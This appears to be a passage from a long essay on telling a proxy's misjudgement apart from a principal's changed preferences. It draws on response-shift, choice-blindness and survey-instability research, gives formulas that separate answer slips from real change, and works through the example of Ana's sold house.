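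Marmura, Getgood and Bryant (2026), in *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, used the then-test with 171 patients who had knee ligament surgery. Before the operation, the patients scored their symptoms at 64.4 on average, where 100 is best. When they rated those same symptoms again from memory, the average was 49.2 a year after surgery and 47.3 after two years. About three-quarters of patients gave a score that differed from their original by at least ten points on at least one measure.

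In a related interview study, the same team showed patients their old scores and asked about the differences. The patients didn't generally accept the old scores as the truth, and said injury and recovery had given them new things to compare themselves with. This is some of the better evidence for changed standards, although people can also invent explanations once someone points out a discrepancy. Marmura and colleagues accept that the gap probably includes some recall error. They had expected life events and coping styles to predict its size, but neither predicted it well.

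The main objection to a then-test is that it measures bad memory. McPhail and Haines tried to separate the two explanations in 101 older patients, who had been in hospital for a median of 38 days. Just before going home, the patients rated their current health, re-rated their health at admission, and tried to recall their original admission rating.

| Rating, from 0 (worst) to 100 (best) | Average |
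|---|---|
| Health on admission, rated at the time | 63.2 |
| Health on admission, re-rated at discharge | 45.7 |
| What patients thought they had said on admission | 47.5 |
| Health at discharge | 72.5 |

The patients had improved by about 9 points according to the ratings they gave at each date, but looking back, they thought they had improved by about 27. Adjusting for errors in recall reduced the second figure to 11, and McPhail and Haines concluded that recall bias accounted for much of the disagreement.

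That conclusion is less secure than it looks. The adjustment takes the improvement patients perceived and adds the error in their recall:

$$(72.5 - 45.7) + (47.5 - 63.2) = 11.1$$

Rearranged, the adjusted figure is the recorded improvement, $72.5 - 63.2 = 9.3$, plus the difference between the two backward-looking ratings, $47.5 - 45.7 = 1.8$. It will therefore be close to the recorded improvement whenever patients give similar answers to "How were you then?" and "What did you say then?" They might do so because their memory is poor, or because they didn't distinguish between the questions. Sprangers, Sawatzky and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, raise another possibility, that adopting a new standard can itself cause recall error by leaving people unable to remember answers they gave under the old one.

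By contrast, *Conventional and retrospective change in health-related quality of life of trauma patients* found that changed standards affected the backward-looking ratings more than recall bias did, especially in people with severe injuries.

Hearing patients think aloud as they answer gives a better idea of what goes wrong. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, had 24 cancer patients do this while answering seven questions before radiotherapy, and again about six weeks later, when they also completed a then-test. In 102 of 162 comparisons, patients described their earlier condition differently or had a different period in mind. Some worked backwards from how they currently felt, much as Ross described. One woman rated her current quality of life 3 out of 7 by comparing it with life before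 cancer, and rated her quality of life before radiotherapy 7 by comparing it with the present.

Not all of these mismatches are failures of memory, because some patients had ignored the instruction to describe a particular week when they were first asked. But a then-test clearly doesn't restore people's earlier point of view. If Ana now rates her month-eight attachment to the house at 9 out of 10, her rating mostly reflects how she sees the past today.

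Changed standards should matter less when a question asks for a definite choice. After a year in hostels, Ana may have a new idea of what "very attached to my home" means, which would make her old rating of 6 hard to interpret. But her old answer to "Would you sell for $400,000?" is still a yes or a no.

### When people think they have changed more than they have

If recall error explains the hospital patients' answers, the patients exaggerated their improvement. People do this outside hospitals too. In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, Conway and Ross (1984) studied students who had signed up for a study skills course, some of whom took it straight away while others went on a waiting list. The course didn't improve grades, but the students who took it later remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. Students on the waiting list showed no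 such bias.

People are probably most likely to overstate a change when they expected one or worked for one. Sprangers and colleagues warn that patients who have invested a lot in a treatment may give answers that justify the effort. People may also be more likely to overstate a change when the past feels remote. In experiments on how people see their former selves, those who believed that personal qualities can change were more critical of a self that felt distant, but not of a recent one.

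If Ana went away to find herself, she may come home believing she changed more than she did. "I used to see the house as just an investment," she tells the proxy, though she never saw it that way. The proxy, who did misjudge her, will be glad to hear this because it excuses the mistake. She is more likely to understate a change that came gradually, with no obvious cause, on a matter where she thinks of herself as consistent, and her feelings about her home could easily be such a matter. Anger at the proxy probably also makes her more likely to understate a change, since a change of heart would weaken her complaint.

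### What memory can still contribute

Ana's memory is most useful when it leads to something others can check. Suppose she says she decided to keep the house in month six, when she was ill in Lisbon and rang a roofer back home for a quote. A hospital bill would confirm the illness and its date. The roofer's diary would be better evidence of her decision, because people who are about to sell a house don't usually ask for quotes on its roof, although a seller might want one before agreeing a price.

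The detail is valuable because it can be checked. People don't necessarily remember facts better than feelings. In a study of Iowa men who tried to recall their answers from ten years before, agreement with the original answers ranged from 88% on one item to 23% on another, with no notable difference between questions about facts and questions about attitudes. Ana may be wrong about the month, or about whether she rang the roofer at all.

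If there is an old record, it makes sense to ask for her recollection before showing it to her. Sprangers and colleagues suggest then asking open questions, such as what people make of the differences between their two sets of answers. In the invented example, Bill's doctor reads out his old notes, and Bill remembers how anxious he had been. Ana might likewise read her instructions from the day she left and say, "Oh yes, the job. I'd forgotten I was so sure I'd get it."

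A note can also suggest a memory to the principal, so her answer adds little if it only repeats the note. If she mentions something the note leaves out, such as a flat she had looked at near the new office, the letting agent may still have her name on file, which would support her account.

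## What the principal's reasons for disagreeing show

Ana can also say why she objects. Her reason is about what she thinks now, so she doesn't need a good memory of month eight to give it, and parts of it may be easy to check. She might say any of these:

- "The house was for my sister if she ever needed it. I told you that before I left."
- "I spent a winter in hostels and found out what a home means to me."
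- "They're building a railway station down the road. The place will be worth half as much again."

Ana's remark about her sister rests on a value already on record, which points to proxy error. Her winter in hostels happened while she was away, so it points to a changed preference. She learned about the station later. If that is her only reason, she wants the same things as before, and her objection may involve neither error nor change.

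Each of these readings depends on a date.

| Ana's reason | If it arose before the sale | If it arose after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Her sister needs the house | Proxy error | Hindsight, because the value is old but the need is new |
| The winter in hostels | Ana changed first, and the proxy acted on an old wish | Ana changed later; no proxy error |
| The railway station | Proxy error if a reasonable check would have revealed the plan, otherwise hindsight | Hindsight |

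Ana may well give all three reasons at once. If she does, it helps to remove them one at a time by asking, for example, "If they cancelled the station, would you still want the house back?" Her answer is only hypothetical, but a quick "of course" suggests that the price isn't her main reason.

Ana may also object to how the proxy sold the house, perhaps at auction without telling her sister, rather than to the sale itself. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) report in *The right face at the wrong place* that people confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted when an incorrect action had led to them, and that this changed their later preferences. Their experiment concerned physical movements, so the parallel is distant. Still, somebody should ask Ana whether she would have minded the sale if the proxy had handled it properly.

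A reason is stronger evidence of proxy error when a principal whose preferences have changed could not easily give the same one. In the earlier example of a hundred principals whose proxies are right 90% of the time, 8 objections come from error and 18 from change. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the misjudged principals can cite a value from the record, but only 10% of the changed ones can. Citing one then raises the chance that the proxy erred from 31% to 73%. If half of the changed principals can find something suitable in an old letter, the chance rises only to 35%. A long, chatty record therefore has a drawback as well as benefits, because it probably contains a remark to support almost any complaint.

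### Checking a reason

Checking whether a reason was available to Ana at departure is a useful first test, though it is better at ruling reasons out than at confirming them. The hostels weren't available to her then, so they can't show that her instructions were mistaken on the day she gave them. Although the garden was available as a reason, so was nearly everything else about the house, and she still said "sell".

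A changed value should also affect Ana's answers to other questions. If she now cares about having a settled home, she will probably want a long lease on her flat and turn down the next job abroad. It is best to ask about these things before she connects them with the sale, and to compare her answers with what she said or did before she left. If several answers have changed in the same direction, her values have probably changed. If she was already turning down jobs abroad two years ago, she may have wanted a settled home all along, and the proxy missed it. If only her answer about the house has changed, the cause is probably something else, such as the price or the shock of finding strangers there.

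One can also check whether Ana applies the reason when it goes against what she wants. Suppose she says that nobody should sell a family home without asking the family. She also owns her late parents' cottage with her sister, and wants to sell it. If she lets her sister refuse, she probably means what she says, though this doesn't show how long she has believed it. If she tries to sell anyway, that is weaker evidence that she doesn't mean it, because people often fall short of principles they sincerely hold.

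The proxy's notes from the day of the offer can also help. Suppose Ana disagrees because of the garden, and the proxy wrote, "She loves the garden, but she won't want to pay for the roof." The proxy considered her reason but gave it less weight than she does now. It may have misjudged how much the garden mattered to her, or she may have come to care more about it since, so we would need an older record of how she weighed a garden against the cost of repairs. If the garden is in her instructions but not in the proxy's notes, the proxy probably overlooked it. If it is in neither, the reason may be new, or she may never have thought to write it down.

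### Reasons that sound right

These checks are necessary because people can sincerely give reasons that had little to do with what they did. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked directly, virtually all of them denied that position had mattered.

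People also credit things that had no effect. In another of the studies, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving out the passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same.

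That agreement between readers and outsiders supports Nisbett and Wilson's explanation. They think that people asked why they did something often don't observe the cause. These people pick a cause that seems plausible, as anybody else would, and are right when the real cause happens to be obvious. Ana may have arrived at her reason in the same way. "I grew up in that house" is the reason a stranger would guess, so we learn little from hearing her say it, even if it is true.

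Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several limits to their studies. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The studies also don't rule out accurate reports, for instance from people who pay close attention while choosing.

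*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to the sceptics, argues that introspection is about the process of deciding, so they are wrong to test it by whether people know what caused that process. If this is right, a shopper could correctly report that she compared the fabrics and took the pair that seemed finest, without knowing that the pair's position made it seem finest.

This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it helps Ana only in part. When she objects to the sale, she may report accurately what she cares about. But people seem to be bad at identifying the causes of their preferences, so she may be wrong about whether the hostels made her care about it. The proxy can believe her when she says that a settled home matters to her now and still want other evidence of when it began to matter.

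### Defending choices they never made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden found a way to catch individual people giving reasons that must be wrong. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. Three times in the series, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

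Participants spotted only 13% of the swaps at the time. The figure rises to at most 26% if we count everyone who later claimed to have noticed something. Participants did no better when the two faces looked very different. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

Most participants explained a choice they hadn't made. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others described the face they had originally chosen, praising a smile while holding a picture of someone solemn, so the original choice sometimes still influenced the explanation. Independent raters compared these explanations with explanations of real choices and found no difference in how detailed, emotional or certain they were.

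A true account of someone's reasons and an invented one can sound alike, so the experiment doesn't establish the radical reading Johansson and colleagues mention, on which people invent most of their reasons even for choices they did make. It does suggest that we shouldn't trust Ana's account much more because it is confident or detailed.

The effect also appeared with groceries, which may seem less trivial than faces as a comparison with a house. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) let supermarket shoppers choose between two jams or two teas and then secretly switched the samples. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and they missed at least half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

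Moral opinions ought to be harder to swap. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles and others rated current controversies, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. A hidden slip of paper then came away from the page and reversed two of the statements, so that "ought to be forbidden", for example, became "ought to be permitted". The ratings for those two statements did not change, so they now expressed the opposite opinion. Participants then read three of the statements aloud and explained their ratings.

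Participants corrected about 47% of the reversals, usually assuming that they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unambiguously for the opposite of what they had first said. The reversals they missed averaged 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Participants with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to notice its reversal, but those who had chosen 1 or 9 still missed it 31% of the time. Participants who said they held strong moral views in general were no more likely to notice reversals than anyone else.

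One objection is that the participants had no real opinion. Hall and colleagues reply that the controversies were prominent in the Swedish media, and that it would be odd to conclude that half the population has no view on them. Another objection is that participants noticed the trick but were too polite to mention it. The researchers had tried to make corrections easy, and they repeatedly asked participants afterwards whether they had suspected anything, which would if anything encourage people to claim they had noticed. In unpublished work that the Lund group cites, people's pupils widened when they detected a swap but not when they apparently missed one.

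A simpler explanation is that participants trusted the page. Forms don't normally change after someone fills them in, so someone who sees her own mark next to a statement has good reason to think she agreed with it. This makes the participants look more sensible, but a principal like Ana could still be misled if her proxy keeps bad records, because she has the same good reason to trust a file with her name on it.

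### False records that become real preferences

A person who accepts a false record may come to agree with it. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the card trick with 40 people, then showed them the same pairs of faces again without swaps. Participants chose the same face again 93% of the time when the experimenter had handed them the right photograph. That fell to 57% after a swap, and to 44% after a swap they hadn't noticed.

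The 44% probably exaggerates the effect, since people may be more likely to miss a swap when they have no strong preference between the faces. The 57% avoids that problem because it includes every swap, noticed or not. A second experiment tested whether people came to like the rejected face just because they had looked at it for longer. In that experiment, participants who held the rejected photograph for ten seconds, knowing that they had rejected it, still chose their original face 78% of the time, compared with about 62% after a swap. The effect therefore seems to depend on people believing that they chose the face, even if they didn't.

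The evidence on how long this lasts is mixed. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) also used faces and found a change in preference shortly after the swap, but it was gone a week later. Changes in political opinions lasted longer in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018). In the first of its two experiments, 140 people rated 12 policy statements on a tablet, which then moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only had to read out where their answers stood, while the others also had to explain them. Everyone could press a button to change an answer, and participants corrected about half of the moved answers.

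When both groups rated the same issues about a week later, they had shifted towards the false answers, and the group that had given reasons had shifted considerably more. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results.

This matters for how anyone questions Ana. Suppose the proxy has recorded its own suggestion as her wish to sell. When she gets home, the proxy shows her the entry and asks why she wanted to sell. She says the roof must have been worrying her. The proxy now has what looks like her confirmation of a wish she never had, along with a reason for it, and by next week she may believe she had that wish.

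A false "keep" entry could also lead Ana to blame a proxy that had understood her. She should therefore give her reason, like her recollections, before she sees any file. Asking her "Is this right?" about an entry is safer than asking "Why did you want this?", though in Strandberg's experiment even people who only read the false answers aloud shifted their views somewhat. Telling her that the file may contain mistakes would probably help too, since the participants in these experiments had no reason to suspect any.

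Ana may be harder to fool about a house than the participants were about a stranger's face. I doubt many owners would accept a file that recorded them as agreeing to give the house away. But a dispute about month eight often concerns vaguer matters, such as how much she minded about the roof, and she could easily accept a wrong entry about those.

### Why choices need reasons

*Moral Change or Noise?* explains why looking only at people's choices, and not their reasons, doesn't work well. In its kidney-allocation study, some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as they made more choices. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. An AI system should probably ignore a change that comes from tiredness and follow one that comes from reflection, but the choices alone couldn't show which it was. The paper concludes that researchers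 need to collect people's reasons as well.

Ana's choices have the same limitation. We might know that she said "sell" at departure and "keep" on return, and that she rejected two flats in between, without knowing whether she had come to value a settled home, heard about the station or merely disliked the flats. Her reason, even a doubtful one, points us to evidence we would not otherwise have known to check. If she mentions the hostels, we can find out when she stayed in them and whether she started asking about permanent jobs soon afterwards.

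### What the proxy's explanation is worth

After hearing her complaint, the proxy will give reasons of its own, such as "I thought you'd be glad to be rid of the roof." If the proxy is a person, it is in much the same position as the shoppers with the stockings, and it also has a claim to defend against. Even if it is honest, it may have come up with this explanation afterwards. A note from the day of the offer deserves more weight.

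An AI agent can produce a fluent explanation on request. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the system reached its decision. Language models' explanations are often unfaithful, as the ARIEL paper warned, so an agent's account of the sale may describe a decision process that never took place.

A faithful explanation can also be wrong about the principal. The agent that cited a false memory entry to explain buying an audiobook may well have accurately reported what led to the purchase. Its explanation would then help developers find the fault, but it would not be evidence of what the user liked.

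Developers can run a check on an AI agent that nobody can run on a human proxy. They can give the agent the records it had in month eight, without the entry about the roof, and see whether it still sells. They should repeat this several times with the entry and several times without it, because the agent's answers may vary between runs. If it sells nine times out of ten either way, the roof probably didn't decide the matter, even if the agent now says it did.

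This test can mislead when a decision had more than one sufficient reason. If the roof and Ana's new job would each have been enough to justify the sale, removing only one of them changes nothing, so the developers would have to remove both. They also need the same version of the agent and a copy of its records from month eight, because an agent that has already stored Ana's complaint is no longer making the same decision.

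## Repeated questions and the difference between change and unsteady answers

Developers can run an AI agent ten times on the same records and count how often it sells. They can't rerun Ana that way, but they can ask her the same question again. If she says "keep" on Monday and "sell" on Thursday without learning anything in between, her objection on Monday may have come from neither a proxy error nor a changed preference.

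In the earlier group of a hundred principals, whose proxies are right 90% of the time and 20% of whom change their preferences, 26 object if their answers are steady. Suppose instead that each principal has a definite wish on return but makes a slip 10% of the time, giving the opposite answer because of tiredness, a bad mood or a misheard question.

| What lies behind the objection | Principals out of 100 |
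|---|---|
| Proxy right, preference changed | 16.2 |
| Proxy wrong, no change | 7.2 |
| Proxy right, no change, the answer was a slip | 7.2 |
| Proxy wrong, preference changed, the answer was a slip | 0.2 |

Objections rise to 30.8, and almost a quarter of them come from principals who would approve on most other days. Another 2.6 principals make the opposite slip, approving when they would normally object.

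### Estimating real change from two disagreement rates

We can use repeated questions to estimate how many people in a group really changed. We ask everyone the same two-option question twice in one sitting and let $f$ be the share whose answers differ. Then we compare each person's answer from before the absence with one from after it, and let $F$ be the share whose answers differ.

The principal's wishes stay the same within a sitting, so two answers to the same question disagree only if exactly one of them is a slip. If each answer has a chance $s$ of being a slip, the chance that they disagree is $f = 2s(1-s)$. A slip rate of 10% gives $f = 0.18$.

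Across the absence, people whose wishes stayed the same still disagree with themselves at rate $f$. People whose wishes changed disagree with themselves unless exactly one answer was a slip, so their rate is $1-f$. If a share $c$ of the group changed,

$$F = (1-c)f + c(1-f), \quad\text{so}\quad c = \frac{F-f}{1-2f}$$

With $f = 0.18$ and $F = 0.308$, this gives $c = 0.128/0.64 = 0.2$. Out of 100 people, 80 kept the same wish, but 14.4 of them gave different answers. The other 20 changed, and 16.4 of them gave different answers. A researcher who counted every disagreement as a change would report that 31% of people changed instead of 20%, and nearly half of the people counted had not changed.

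The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The question is the same each time and has only two options.
- Slips are equally common on every occasion.
- One slip doesn't make another more likely.
- Unsteady people are no more likely than others to change their wishes.

Memory is the most obvious reason slips might not be independent. If people remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, $f$ comes out too low and the formula overestimates real change. For example, if $f$ appears to be 0.05 when it should be 0.18, the estimate of real change rises from 20% to 29%. A bad mood that lasts the whole sitting has the same effect, because it pushes both answers in the same direction.

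The last assumption is also doubtful, since people without a clear initial preference seem to change the most. If they do, the formula underestimates change, because it is also hardest to detect in their answers.

The estimate is also imprecise when the groups are small. If we measure each rate in a separate group of a hundred people, the standard error of the 20% estimate is about 8 percentage points.

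### How unsteady ordinary answers are

An $f$ of 0.18 is not extreme. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) draws on 59 surveys and puts the usual rate at about 25%, even when nothing material has changed and people don't remember the first question. King (2026), in slides of the same title, gives that rate for two-option questions. According to PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate*, about 23% of people change their answer within a single survey, and neither better wording nor stricter screening of respondents reduces this much.

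A rate that high would account for most of the change in the six-year American survey of treatment wishes. With $f = 0.23$, the share of people who changed their answer about severe pain falls from 24% to 2%. The share for severe disability falls from 14% to below zero, which is impossible, so people must answer that question more steadily than a typical survey question. We therefore can't use the $f$ from one question to correct another.

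The same $f$ can also come from very different groups. Everyone might slip 10% of the time, or 64% of people might never slip while the other 36% have no wish and answer by a mental coin toss. Both groups give $f = 0.18$, and the formula returns 20% for both, but in the second group that figure applies only to the 64% who had a wish that could change.

Repeating the question more times helps tell these groups apart. If someone asks it four times and the answers are independent, about 5% of people in the first group will give each answer twice, compared with 13.5% in the second.

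Researchers disagree about which picture is more accurate. *Is Survey Instability Due to Respondents Who Don't Understand Politics* concludes that people have stable preferences but make errors in reporting them, partly because their minds wander. Smith and Stephenson's *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, an early study of repeated questions in the US General Social Survey, gives more weight to the possibility that people are undecided. Its example is someone who thinks the ideal number of children is "five or six". When the interviewer presses for a single number, that person might say five one time and six the next without having changed their view.

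Some unsteadiness doesn't come from the person who answers. Smith and Stephenson count seven steps in a face-to-face interview, from the interviewer reading the printed question to the interviewer writing down the answer, and a mistake can happen at each. If Ana says "I'd have kept it" over a bad phone line and the proxy hears "I'd have skipped it", somebody will later find an inconsistency that she didn't cause.

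### What asking again can reveal about one principal

The formula is about groups, but the same reasoning applies to Ana. Suppose she said "sell" once when she left and says "keep" once on return. If we assume a 10% slip rate, a 20% chance of real change, and no reason beforehand to think she preferred one option to the other, the chance that she really changed is only 53%.

If someone asks her twice more on return and she says "keep" both times, the chance that her preference changed rises to 69%. Further questions barely raise it, because by then it is almost certain that she wants to keep the house. Her answer at departure may still have been a slip, and questions asked after her return can't test that.

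Asking twice before she leaves is much more useful. If she said "sell" on two separate occasions before leaving and "keep" three times after returning, the chance of a real change is 95%, assuming she answered afresh each time instead of repeating what she remembered saying. The second question takes a few minutes and could prevent a long argument.

If her three answers on return are "keep", "sell" and "keep", the chance of a real change is 53%, the same as after a single "keep", because the "sell" cancels one of the two "keep" answers.

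### Three waves of graded answers

Answers are often graded, such as a rating from 0 to 10 of how much Ana wants to keep the house. Researchers usually compare two sets of graded answers by their correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same relative position and 0 if the earlier answers don't help predict the later ones. In 1969 D. R. Heise published a method that separates unsteadiness from change by using answers the same people gave at three different times. R Documentation's *heise* describes software that applies the method.

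The method estimates reliability and stability. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences between them rather than slips, so unsteady answers lower it. Stability is the correlation between people's real positions at two dates, which falls when those positions change.

Let $R$ be the reliability, which the method assumes is the same in every wave, and let $k_{12}$ be the stability between waves 1 and 2. The observed correlations are then

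$$r_{12} = R\,k_{12}, \qquad r_{23} = R\,k_{23}, \qquad r_{13} = R\,k_{12}\,k_{23}$$

The last equation assumes that a person's next position depends on where they are now and not on where they were before. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only the reliability, and the stability over the whole period follows from it:

$$R = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{23}}{r_{13}}, \qquad k_{13} = \frac{r_{13}}{R} = \frac{r_{13}^2}{r_{12}\,r_{23}}$$

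If $r_{12} = r_{23} = 0.6$ and $r_{13} = 0.5$, reliability is $0.36/0.5 = 0.72$ and stability from wave 1 to wave 3 is $0.25/0.36$, or about 0.69. Both unsteady answers and real change lowered the correlations.

With only two waves, we would have a single correlation of 0.6. It could mean that nobody changed and the answers were unsteady ($R = 0.6$, $k_{12} = 1$), or that the answers were perfectly steady and people changed a good deal ($R = 1$, $k_{12} = 0.6$), or anything in between. Smith and Stephenson call this the fundamental problem of asking twice, since the same disagreement measures both error and change. (The two-option formula avoids the problem because it uses a third answer, the repeat within one sitting.)

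A third wave helps separate slips from change. Slips lower the correlation by the same amount whether the waves are a month or a year apart, while change lowers it more as the gap grows. If $r_{13}$ were also 0.6, the correlation would be no lower over the longer gap, and the method would attribute everything to unsteady answers. If $r_{13}$ fell to 0.36, it would attribute everything to change.

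However, *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* warns that the method's estimates can vary greatly from sample to sample, especially when stability is low. In the example, with a hundred people, the standard error on $r_{13}$ is about 0.075. An error of that size in $r_{13}$ alone would move the estimated stability from 0.69 down to 0.50 or up to 0.92.

The same paper shows that small violations of the assumption about how people change can bias the estimates a lot. Returning to an old view is one such violation. Suppose many travellers are homesick halfway through a trip, then return to roughly their original feelings about their houses. If $r_{13}$ is 0.7 while the other two correlations are 0.6, the formula gives a stability of 1.36, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

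An impossible result shows that something is wrong, but often there will be no such sign. *Measuring Issue Preferences* (2017) points out that three waves don't contain enough information to test how well the model fits. With three correlations and three unknowns, the model will usually produce an answer whether or not its assumptions hold. A fourth wave would provide a check.

Heise's method also misses change that moves everyone equally. If fourteen months abroad made every traveller two points keener on having a home, their relative positions would stay the same and stability would be 1. Repeated falsehoods also look reliable. If Ana is embarrassed about needing the money and says each time that she never wanted to sell, her answers will be consistent but wrong, which is why Smith and Stephenson refuse to define reliability as consistency.

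### Unsteady judgements about kidney patients

*Moral Change or Noise?*, by Vijay Keswani and colleagues, is a detailed study of unsteady answers over a short period. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The researchers described each patient by eight facts, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and expected extra years of life.

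Each session contained 60 such pairs, and participants took part in up to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the side on which each patient appeared to make pairs harder to recognise. They analysed the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

On average, participants departed from their own usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. This measures something closer to the slip rate $s$ than to $f$. If slips were independent, two answers to the same pair would disagree roughly 11% to 32% of the time. The study also pools repeats within a session with repeats days apart, so it doesn't separate $f$ from $F$.

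Answers were steadiest when seven facts favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. They were less steady when the facts were evenly divided, when participants took more facts into account and, to a modest extent, when participants took longer to decide. People wavered most when the choice was hard, so the variation wasn't purely random. If Ana was close to indifferent between $400,000 and her house, we should expect her to waver too.

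The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each participant's choices in each session to estimate how much weight the participant gave each fact. They then tested how often a participant's models from different sessions would make the same choice in new pairs. Agreement fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. This is weak evidence of real drift, because unsteady answers alone would make the models differ by about the same amount regardless of the gap.

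Splitting participants near the median on each measure produced four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | Participants | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important fact |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | Narrowed in the same way, from a more complicated start |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Kept weighing many facts, with little change |
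| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | Kept weighing many facts, but shifted the weights |

The group sizes don't measure how many people are unsteady, because a median split puts about half the participants on each side however steady they are. The two measures also overlap, since someone who answers erratically will produce a different fitted model each session even if their values never change. This may be why so many participants were low on both.

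People who answered less steadily were harder to predict. AI models trained on each person's own choices had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for the 153 participants who were less steady on both measures than for the steadiest group. For a language model trained on everybody's choices together, the gap was 5 points. Among the least steady participants, models trained on three of the four sessions tested also got worse the further ahead they had to predict. This fits real change, though it could also reflect growing carelessness. Developers can give recent choices more weight if preferences are changing, or use a training method that tolerates random errors if people are becoming careless.

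On average, a little over eight days passed between the first session and the end of the fifth, so the study can't show whether answers would change over fourteen months. Participants were also members of the public deciding about imaginary patients. Their choices don't reveal their motives, and their own accounts may be unreliable, since the groups with steadier answers said more facts mattered to them than their choices suggested.

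### The ceiling on measured accuracy

If a principal's answers are unsteady, even a proxy that predicts her preferences perfectly will seem to make mistakes. Suppose 10% of Ana's answers don't reflect what she really wants. A proxy that always picks what she really wants will match only 90% of her answers.

If the proxy's mistakes have nothing to do with people's slips, the earlier correction for changed preferences works for slips as well. With $m$ as the share of answers the proxy matches, its real accuracy is

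$$a = \frac{m-s}{1-2s}$$

The medical surrogates who matched 68% of patients' answers may therefore have been somewhat more accurate than that figure. With a slip rate of 10%, their corrected accuracy would be 72.5%, so they would still be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Kim (2014), in *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons*, uses the ceiling to criticise the patient preference predictor, a proposed statistical model for predicting which treatments an incapacitated patient would want. He argues that nobody could validate such a model beyond the reliability of people's own preferences about future treatment, which he puts at 60% to 80%. That is no better than the average accuracy of surrogates, so researchers might never be able to show that the model is better. *Psychometric evaluation of a decision quality instrument for medication decisions* later reported a retest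 reliability in a similar range, 0.66, for a question about whether patients with depression wanted medication, although a reliability coefficient isn't the same as a percentage of matching answers.

Kim is right that there is a ceiling on how often a proxy can match a person's answers, but it is higher than he suggests. Ana may slip in either of her two answers, while a proxy's prediction is compared with only one answer, so only one slip is possible. If people repeat their answer to a two-option question 60% to 80% of the time, and slips are independent, a perfect predictor would match 72% to 89% of single answers.

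Researchers can also raise the maximum accuracy a predictor can reach by asking each person three times and using the majority answer. A perfect predictor would then match that answer 81% to 96% of the time. This is more expensive, and patients may resent repeatedly answering the same grim question, but it would test a predictor much better than a single answer does.

Kim also thinks a sizeable minority of people may have no preference to predict, and this objection is harder to overcome. Someone who picks between two options at random will still give a majority answer after being asked three times, but that answer won't reflect a preference.

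### When dividing by self-agreement is fair

Some researchers account for the ceiling by comparing a model's accuracy with people's own test-retest agreement. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,052 American adults. Each participant spoke with an AI interviewer for about two hours, then completed surveys, experiments and economic games. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

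In the 2026 version of the paper, a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, imitated each participant on 150 questions from the General Social Survey. The researchers left the questions it had to predict out of the survey answers they gave it.

| Source of the prediction | Match with the participant's answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Claude, given demographic facts only | 60.4% |
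| Claude, given the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller model, also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing 59.3 by 79.5 gives 75% even for a method that knows nothing about the individual, so the 92% from dividing 72.8 by 79.5 is less impressive than it sounds. It is more informative to measure how much of the distance from 59.3 to 79.5 a simulation covers. The best simulation that relied only on prompting covers about two-thirds of it, and the one based on demographic facts covers about a twentieth.

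The 79.5% is the score a proxy would get by copying what the participant said two weeks earlier, slips included, so it isn't an upper limit either. If every question had two options and slips were independent, a simulation that matched everyone's steady views would score about 88%. Many questions had more than two options, so the true ceiling is uncertain, but it is probably higher than 79.5%.

For graded answers, the standard way to correct for this is to divide the correlation between simulation and participant by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Park and colleagues report that this raises the correlation from 0.64 to 0.74 on graded survey questions, where participants' retest correlation was 0.76. Even with a reliability of 0.76, a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of about 0.87.

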